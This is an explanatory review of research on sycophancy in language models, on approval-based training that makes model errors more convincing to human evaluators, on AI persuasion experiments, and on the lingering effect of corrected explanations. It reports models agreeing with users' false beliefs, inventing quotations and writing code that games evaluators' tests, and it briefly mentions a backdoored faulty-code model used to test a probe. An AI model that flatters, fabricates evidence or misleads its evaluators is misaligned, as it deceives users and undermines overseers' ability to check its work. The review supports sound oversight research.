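A sycophantic model, one that adopts its user's views, will confirm the user's false beliefs even on questions it could have answered correctly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that people reward this tendency. They analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred, although people also preferred truthful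 responses.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing responses, because the researchers had chosen each one from 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no reasons. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

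Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small preference among raters can make a model more likely to agree with users' false claims. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its responses and corrects it in the rest. Raters shown one response of each kind pick the agreeing one 60% of the time, so it earns a higher reward. In an idealised version of training, the probability of each response changes in proportion to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how strongly training favours higher rewards. The 60–40 preference multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. The model would then agree 39% of the time if β is 1 and 76% if β is 5.

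If raters picked the correction 60% of the time instead, the same training would make agreement rarer. Shapira and colleagues found both situations when they tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

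Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters may prefer responses that match their own beliefs, in which case they would reward agreement whenever they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes a question also rates the responses. If raters do favour their own beliefs, a model could also learn popular misconceptions when the user hasn't expressed an opinion. For example, a rater who thinks that everyone has fingerprints would approve of the paragraph saying so.

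Newer measurements suggest that training on approval is only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, in which models learn from example responses. One of the largest later increases came after preference training, when a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers raised one model's rate of agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%. Human approval may still have an earlier influence if developers take their example responses from models already trained on it.

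Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already leaned toward an answer that someone suggested in the question, and more so if that person was a professor. But they mostly kept their answer when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models gave in to this objection more often after they were trained on example responses. Preference training then made this less common in one family of models and more common in another.

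The models gave in more readily when the user named a different answer. If the question included the user's wrong suggestion, trained models got wrong 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. If the user made the suggestion after the model had answered, the models abandoned 61% to 100% of their correct answers. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so larger models that reason first may give in less often. An evaluator who tests one of these models by proposing a different answer would often get agreement whether or not the proposal was right.

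## How the effect changes as models are trained and become more capable

How many errors people accept depends on how often a model is wrong and how often people accept its wrong answers. As models improve, the first rate can fall while the second rises. Suppose an older model is wrong on 30% of questions and people accept 40% of its wrong answers, so 12% of all its answers are errors that people accept. If a newer model is wrong on only 10% of questions but people accept 70% of its wrong answers, that share falls to 7%. People accept fewer errors overall from the newer model, but they are more likely to accept any given error it makes.

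On hard questions that both models get wrong half the time, if people accept each model's wrong answers at the same rate as before, the errors they accept rise from 20% of answers with the older model to 35% with the newer one. Someone who does the easy work alone and asks the AI only about hard problems would be worse off with the newer model.

The acceptance rate can rise without the model becoming more persuasive. Of the older model's 30 errors in every 100 answers, 20 might be on fairly easy questions, where people accept 25% of them, and 10 on hard questions, where people accept 70%. The overall acceptance rate would then be 40%. If the newer model stopped making errors on the easy questions and changed in no other way, its acceptance rate would be 70%, though people would accept the same share of its errors on hard questions as before. To find out whether a model has become more convincing,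 researchers have to compare it with its predecessor on questions that both get wrong.

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several model families that are now old. The early models often avoided a question. Larger models, and those trained further to follow instructions, more often gave a sensible-looking wrong answer instead. This gave people more errors to accept, and on difficult questions they frequently overlooked the mistake.

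### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is the best-known test of whether training makes a model's errors more convincing. It used small models from 2023. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-option questions about the long texts in QuALITY and argued for its answers. The researchers then trained it with one of two reward models, one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from different models, and one that had learned from the judges' verdicts in Khan's experiments. A second small model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. That reward stood in for human approval, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

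People then judged the models' work from before and after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each and could refer to the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The acceptance rates in the table cover only the questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
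|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judges' verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

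Each question had only two options, so a model that was wrong both before and after training gave the same wrong answer both times. Only its argument changed, so the rise of about 24 percentage points in wrong answers accepted must come from more persuasive arguments for the same mistake. The programs came without any explanation, so the rise in wrong programs accepted, from 29.6% to 47.9%, comes from code that looks right.

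The published approval and error rates also allow a rough estimate of how acceptance of right answers changed. Approval rises when people accept more answers of either kind, whereas the error rate rises when they accept more wrong answers and falls when they accept more right ones. If about half of the answers to the questions and about 35% of the programs were right both before and after training, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 17 to 22 points across the three tests, while acceptance of right answers changed by about +2, −10 and 0 points. In most experiments that add an explanation to an answer, people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. In these tests, they seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

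The evaluators' comments suggest how training made the model's wrong answers more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and then switched to defending the other, as ChatGPT did in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, and evaluators noticed. After training, it argued consistently for one side. It also made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted its answer because the statistics supported it. The model trained to write code split its programs into fewer functions, which made them harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

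As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

### Whether ordinary training has this effect

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They noticed that their trained models answered "A" nearly every time in some runs and "B" nearly every time in others. They traced this to the training code, which cut each text off after a few hundred words and gave the reward models none of it. GPT-4o judged about 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the shortened texts. A model that can't find the answer, and whose reward model can't check it, can increase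 its reward only by sounding better.

A repeat of one of the three tests used Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. Both the model and the reward model received the full text, and the model reasoned before it answered. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When the texts were shortened again but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

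*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do it. They add that they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long document.

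The reply has a point about raters, but the evaluators in the experiment had the text in front of them, and raters can usually check something. The bigger problem is that the model was right about half the time on two-option questions, which means it was guessing. Training improved its case for whichever answer it had guessed, so the experiment is closer to a consultancy with assigned answers than to a chatbot that knows most of what people ask it. The experiment does show that a model can learn, without being told to, to write arguments that mislead people who have the evidence. It provides little evidence about how often this happens when the model could earn the same reward by being right.

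The programming result is less in doubt. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long and got cut off, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. They did not repeat the programming test or any of the human evaluations, so nobody has yet shown whether training a newer model on approval makes people accept more wrong answers.

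In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The paper is sometimes cited as confirmation of the effect, but these results measure ratings and wording, so they don't show whether anyone believed something false as a result.

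### Unintended and instructed persuasion

Most experiments on persuasive AI instruct a model to persuade, as with the assigned advocates in consultancies or the model that wrote Danry's deceptive explanations. In the training experiment, nobody asked the model to mislead anyone. The two kinds of persuasion may need different defences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports a test of this using a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, the probe separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly (0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). On the model trained on approval, it did hardly better than guessing.

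The researchers conclude that a detector that works on instructed deception may fail on unintended deception. A simpler possible explanation for such a failure is that a model that writes faulty programs on a trigger internally distinguishes the cases where it does so from those where it doesn't, while a model that is merely mistaken may have no such distinction for a probe to detect.

When a model is told to argue for a wrong answer, its persuasiveness still gives a rough upper limit on how convincing its ordinary errors could become, unless it is reluctant to argue for something false.

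### Models against paid human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared how well models and paid people persuade others. In their first study, quiz takers answered ten two-option questions (trivia, illusions and forecasts) while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

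A second study used DeepSeek v3 but had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study on the two types of question that both studies included. In the table, a quiz taker who chose the persuader's answer counts as accepting it.

| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
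| First study: paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Shared question types: DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 1.79 | −0.50 |
| Shared question types: paid people | 89.8% | 28.2% | 1.84 | −0.35 |

Both models misled people more often than the paid persuaders did, but only Claude was also significantly better at leading them to right answers. Quiz takers were almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′) with a model as with a person, but they were more willing to accept whatever answer the model argued for (c). Written explanations had roughly the same effect on people in the experiments with links and documents.

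In the table, Claude misled people 11 points more often than DeepSeek. Most of that gap comes from the questions, because the human persuaders in the DeepSeek study also did 7 points worse on the question types the studies shared. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders on wrong answers was 10.3 points, and DeepSeek's was 6.5. The studies ran separately, so even that difference is uncertain.

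Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right in the first study and 75.3% in the second. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. On all of its questions, DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5. By the break-even rule, h/(g + h), talking to Claude would help on balance only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. For DeepSeek, the threshold is about 68%. The experiment had no group that saw only the persuader's answer, so these figures combine the effects of the answer and the argument.

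### People became warier over ten questions

The models' advantage shrank during the quiz. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, while DeepSeek began about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders stayed level. Nearly all of the decline came on questions where the model was defending a wrong answer. Acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while the small fall for its right answers could be due to chance.

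Liu and colleagues think that people learned to discount the model after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. Among quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while a model argued against it, acceptance of Claude's answers fell from 72.6% before that experience to 60.5% after it. Acceptance barely changed after the same experience with a human persuader. Repetition is another possible cause, since a model that counted rhetorical habits in the chats found far more repeated ones in chats with Claude and DeepSeek than in chats with human persuaders.

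This is encouraging, but an everyday user would have far fewer chances to learn. A quiz taker met about five false arguments in ten questions. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, a user would need to ask about a hundred questions to meet as many, and would have to notice them outside an experiment in which half the answers were wrong by design. Making a model more accurate therefore gives people less of the experience that teaches them when to doubt it.

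The researchers also looked for features of the text that might explain Claude's success. Its messages were about five times as long as the human ones and used more difficult words. But only the frequency of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" clearly accounted for a small part of its advantage. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

### Size, training and accuracy

The largest study of persuasive AI concerns political opinions, which can't be scored as right or wrong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models that the researchers had told to change the participant's mind. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

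Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points to the change in opinion. Later training had a larger effect. In a direct comparison of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, about equal in size and released seven months apart, the newer one changed opinions by 3.5 points more, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower.

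As models became more persuasive, they often became less accurate. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, open-weight models became 2.3 points more persuasive and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried, but with that instruction only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

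The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion was associated with the number of checkable claims, at about 0.3 points for each extra one. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was estimated to produce 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 in the average conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, which is too many for a person to check in a few minutes.

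Larger models were more accurate when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, so size alone doesn't make a model less accurate. Accuracy varied widely among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, and GPT-4.5's rate of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of the much older GPT-3.5.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares recent models more closely. Its two experiments, with 19,145 people, tested seven models on the same two issues, the American minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first, chatting with Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for the tuition proposal by 22.4 points and chatting with Grok 4 raised it by 18.8, while a real campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments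 and Grok the least. However, the gap between the most and least persuasive models on tuition is slightly under two standard errors, while the gap between the average model and the advertisement is far larger than chance would explain.

Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to argue with facts, which was very effective in the British study, made GPT-4.1 less persuasive (12.7 points compared with 17.1) and Claude Sonnet 4 very slightly more persuasive. Findings about what makes one model persuasive may therefore not apply to others.

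This is the closest any study described here comes to holding the task fixed and varying the model, but it measures opinions. No study described here gives people the same questions with wrong answers from successive generations of models and counts how many of those answers they accept.

Most of the data on human evaluators come from experiments with models much less capable than those of late 2026. The headline and fact-checking experiments and the main debate experiments used GPT-4 or older models. The models in the experiment on training with approval were small even for 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also from that year. The newest models in the political experiments are from late 2025. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like those in these studies, so the share of answers that are accepted errors has probably fallen. It is unknown how convincing the remaining errors are,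 and the old acceptance rates don't show whether people would accept them more or less often.

### Reasoning models persuading other models

The effect of reasoning has been tested more often with models as the audience. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that another model had answered correctly. The other model switched to the wrong answer about 21 percentage points more often on average when the argument included the persuading model's reasoning trace.

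The researchers then replaced the trace with other text to see what had caused the increase.

| What came with the argument | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No trace | 46.3% |
| The model's own trace | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's trace on the same question | 32.4% |

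Most of the trace's effect therefore came from its length, since padding worked nearly as well and repetition worked better. Content mattered when it conflicted with the argument, as it presumably did in the last row. These results shouldn't be applied to people, who would notice a page of padding. In the hiring experiment with Gemini's reasoning, three paragraphs persuaded people no more than one did.

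Reasoning before replying also made the models being persuaded less likely to give up right answers, by 10.4 points when they saw the other model's trace and by 3.4 points when they didn't. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but more capable persuaders were not noticeably more successful. If the same is true of the models that developers use to check other models' work, using a better checker would stop more wrong answers from being accepted than weakening the model being checked. The researchers' prompt telling models to look for unsupported or merely rhetorical claims also made them harder to persuade, but the researchers warn that it can stop a model from changing its mind when it should.

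## What remains after a wrong explanation is refuted or withdrawn

An evaluator who accepts a wrong answer may later learn of the mistake when a colleague points it out or the developer withdraws the answer. Even after the evaluator stops believing the answer, they can still reason from the explanation that came with it. Psychologists use the term "continued influence" for a claim's effect on people's reasoning after they have learned that it is false.

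### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In an early demonstration, *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), researchers told students that they had done well or badly at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers later explained that the scores were made up. The students understood, but still rated their own ability much as the false scores had suggested.

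*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether the same thing happens to a theory about the world. In the first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and the choices each had made on a test of risk-taking. For half the students the successful firefighter was the risk-taker, and for the other half he was the cautious one. Everyone then wrote a page explaining the connection. Two thirds of them next learned that the researchers had invented the evidence, had given other students the opposite evidence, and didn't know the true relationship. Finally, the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. Another ten students made the estimates without seeing any evidence.

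The table shows how many percentage points more often they expected successful firefighters to choose it.

| What students had read | Not told it was invented | Told it was invented |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers succeed | +51.8 | +36.0 |
| Cautious people succeed | −14.2 | −1.3 |
| Nothing | +25.5 | – |

Learning that the evidence was fictitious should have brought both groups back to about +25. Instead, 37 points of the original 66-point gap between them remained. On two other measures, about 70% of the gap remained. Most of the belief survived the debriefing, though Anderson and his colleagues go a little far in calling its effect minimal, since it reduced the gap by 30% to 43%.

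They think the explanations were partly responsible. Someone who has worked out why risk-takers would make good firefighters has a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on the two case studies, so the reason remains when the case studies are discredited. They give the example of a scientist who has explained why early humans might have lived in a region, and still thinks it likely after the fossils turn out to be worthless. In their second experiment, only some of the students had to write an explanation, and the results again suggested that explaining a belief helps it survive being discredited.

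Keeping some of the belief isn't obviously irrational, since a student may have found a good argument while writing. But the researchers randomly assigned each student a side to argue, and the students apparently didn't allow for the argument they would have found on the other side. People who read one-sided legal summaries in Brenner's study made much the same mistake.

ChatGPT's paragraph on fingerprints could have a similar effect. Its claims about gestation and identical twins are still true after the reader learns about adermatoglyphia, and they still seem to support the wrong answer.

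### The warehouse fire

Most later work copies an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994). *I Know It's False, but I Keep Thinking as if It Were True* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes it and repeats it with French speakers. Participants read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. The sixth message reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the closet. The thirteenth, from a police investigator, corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. A comparison group read from the start that the closet was empty.

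Participants then answered questions such as where the explosions had probably happened. In the original study, both groups remembered the story about equally well, but those who had read the retracted claim referred to the paint and gas much more often, by about 1.5 standard deviations. Laurent and his colleagues had 44 people divide ten points among four possible answers to each question, and the retracted claim still influenced their answers.

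Another attempt to repeat the study is hard to interpret because of its comparison group. That group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty, and they mentioned the paint and gas as often as people who had first read the claim as fact. The researchers thought that merely mentioning the paint had influenced both groups. Laurent and his colleagues reply that the result could equally mean that the correction had worked completely.

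Johnson and Seifert also found that replacing the discredited cause with a different one weakened the original's influence. Correcting the claim immediately didn't help, since people drew as many inferences from it as when the correction came later. In a related conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that people kept using a discredited claim if it had explained the event, but not if the story had only mentioned the same thing in passing.

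This suggests that an explanation is the kind of text most likely to keep influencing people after it is refuted or withdrawn, because its purpose is to supply the reason for an answer. But the effect doesn't always appear. *Did he or didn't he*, a study of retracted accusations against people, notes that earlier results on such accusations are mixed, perhaps because a claim keeps its influence only if it fits with the other things people have read.

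### Why corrections fall short

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the continued influence of corrected claims, and more than one may be right. One is that readers build a mental model of what happened, and removing the cause leaves a gap in it. Readers may keep blaming paint for a fire after learning there was no paint, because the explosions are hard to make sense of without fuel. This would explain why a replacement cause helps. Another explanation is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. People may also not fully believe the correction.

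*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested the first two explanations against each other. In the study, 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence of this. The researchers described each reporter either as a journalist with a record of accuracy or as a blogger who had spread falsehoods. Some participants read the description just before the reporter's statement, and others only after they had read the statement and answered questions about it. About 45 minutes later, everyone rated how much they agreed with the original accusation.

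A credible accuser made the accusation last longer and a credible corrector weakened it, but only when people knew whom they were reading in advance, not when they found out afterwards. Hey and her colleagues conclude that people decide how much to believe a claim while building their mental model, and that memory failures alone can't explain continued influence.

The result is useful, but forgetting might explain it. People who learned about the reporters late had to connect each description with a name they had already read, then remember the connection for 45 minutes. Some may have forgotten who had said what.

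*Vaccination against misinformation* reports that people who had not been warned about misinformation beforehand believed the original claim more than its retraction when the source of the retraction was an expert or seemed trustworthy. The paper suggests that people see the retraction as the statement that contradicts what they already know, so it seems less reliable. Some doubt is reasonable here, because a reader of the warehouse story has only two conflicting reports to go on. Disbelief is harder to justify in the firefighter experiment, where the same people who had supplied the evidence said they had made it up.

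These accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem is a gap, the correction should give the right answer and explain it. If people fail to recall the correction, they need a reminder when they next face a similar question. If they don't believe it, they need evidence they can check. The fact about adermatoglyphia would fill the gap and give people something to check, but just marking the answer "incorrect" would do neither.

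### Warnings and reminders

In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010), some participants received a detailed warning about continued influence before they read a story. This reduced the influence of a retracted claim but didn't remove it. A general reminder that people don't always check facts before publishing them worked less well. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative explanation worked better than the warning alone, but some influence remained.

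The wording of the correction also matters. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, which tracked readers' eye movements, found that corrections reduced the influence of a false claim more when they restated it. People also remembered both the claim and its retraction better. Researchers had earlier worried that repeating a false claim in order to deny it would make it more familiar and so more believable. Given these results, an evaluator probably needs to see which statement was wrong, next to what is right.

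### What people keep from an AI's mistakes

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether wrong explanations damage what people learn from an AI. In the study, 160 people classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. During the main task, some had no help, while others saw the AI's answer alone or with an explanation by GPT-4o. The answers were always right, but one group's explanations were wrong, for example describing features of Art Deco as typical of Art Nouveau. Everyone then classified six more buildings without help.

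| Help during the main task | Accuracy with the help | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task themselves. The group given wrong explanations later scored 9 percentage points lower than the group given right ones, or about half a building out of six, and the difference is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085, one-sided). The group given wrong explanations scored only 2 points lower than people who had seen the answers alone, and 12 points higher than people who had had no help. People seem to have learned something from seeing the right labels on twelve buildings, whether or not the explanations were right.

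The evidence that wrong explanations affected people's reasons is somewhat better. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. People who had read wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046). They could recognise the buildings about as well but were worse at saying what made them Art Deco, which could matter for a later question that depends on the reason rather than the label. However, nobody told these participants that the explanations had been wrong, so the experiment measures the lasting effect of wrong explanations that were never corrected.

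People can also pick up an AI's mistakes when it gives no explanation. In 2023, Vicente and Matute had people classify fictional tissue samples with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of sample. Participants kept making the same mistake after the AI was gone, although they could do the task well without it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings prevent this.

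Participants decided whether a sample had more dark or light cells, which determined whether the patient had a fictitious disease. In the first 60 trials, the AI's verdict appeared above each sample. It was wrong on ten of them, always those with one particular 60–40 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI. The table gives their error rates on that mix.

| What participants heard about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, alone |
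|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning about errors | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning about errors | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

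Errors fell once the AI was gone, but in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still made about four times as many as people who had never used it. The warned group made fewer errors than the unwarned group in every comparison, though the differences were often small. In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while people had the AI. Once it was gone, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had it, and the researchers conclude that the warning protected them. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the second experiment is the better evidence that warnings help.

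The warnings had no detectable effect on how people classified ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned participants classified these samples in the direction of the AI's mistake about equally often. In the third, people who had worked with the AI tended to do so more than people who had not.

Most participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, over 80% of those who used it said so, and their average estimate of its error rate was about 20%, close to the true 17%. People can evidently know how often a system is wrong without recognizing which of its error patterns they have picked up.

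### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

An AI can also correct people's wrong judgments. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. After each first judgment, GPT-4o argued for the right answer. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations where they had started out wrong, and the dialogues raised accuracy by about 21 points on average.

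The benefit didn't extend to new items. At the end of each session people judged fresh headlines without the AI, and they did 15.3 points worse in the final week than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes. The researchers describe this as a decline in people's ability to detect misinformation, but the study had no group that never used the AI, so boredom or tiredness might account for some of the drop. Accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. The safer conclusion is that correcting people on particular items didn't make them better at judging others.

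### How far the classic findings carry over

No published experiment seems to have shown people a language model's wrong explanation, refuted it, and then measured whether it still affected their judgment compared with a wrong answer given without an explanation. The closest experiment tested prevention. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?*, told people that an AI had predicted a low salary for a man called Tom. Some also read explanations, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. They were more willing to recommend such changes to Tom as a way of raising his pay. A note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, not causes, brought recommendations down to about the level of people who had seen no explanations. But participants saw the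 note before and alongside the explanations, so the result doesn't show that a later correction would work.

The classic experiments make it likely that refuted AI explanations have some continued influence. An AI's explanation gives a reason for its answer, as the paint did for the fire, and is usually coherent. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Anderson's students wrote their own explanations, and people who only read an explanation may hold on to it less. The warehouse questions measured inferences about an event, whereas an evaluator who has just learned that an answer is wrong can reject it. Continued influence is more likely when the evaluator judges a related answer and doesn't realise they are still relying on the refuted reason.

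If Hey's results carry over, a wrong explanation should last longer in people who trusted the AI when they read it, and telling them afterwards that the AI is unreliable may do little. But a retraction by the same AI might also convince those people more than others. None of the experiments described here tested this.

### Rating many similar answers in a row

People who rate answers for training often see many responses from the same model to related questions, much as Vicente and Matute's participants saw 60 samples. If the model repeats a mistake, a rater may learn it as a rule and apply it to later answers, even those without an explanation. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning later had an error rate 18 points higher on the affected samples than people who had never used it. If one item in six is affected, that lowers overall accuracy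 by only 3 points, which is easy to miss. Raters who have worked through the same batch could also come to share the mistake, as raters who read the same critique can.

A developer could check for this by mixing in questions that raters answer without the AI, especially questions of a kind the model is known to get wrong, and comparing the results with those of people who haven't seen its answers. When the developer finds an error, raters should see the false statement, the right answer and the reason for it, and then recheck similar answers they rated earlier. Quick feedback is still worthwhile because it limits how many answers a mistake can affect, but Johnson and Seifert's results suggest that it won't undo the mistake's influence by itself. Telling raters the error rate at the start is easy, and having them answer first or read a critique before deciding might keep them from accepting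 some wrong explanations.

Researchers face the same problem when each participant judges some answers with explanations and others without. If the questions are related, an explanation early in the session can affect a later judgment in the answer-only condition, which would make the two conditions look more alike than they are. Assigning each participant to only one condition avoids this but requires a larger experiment.
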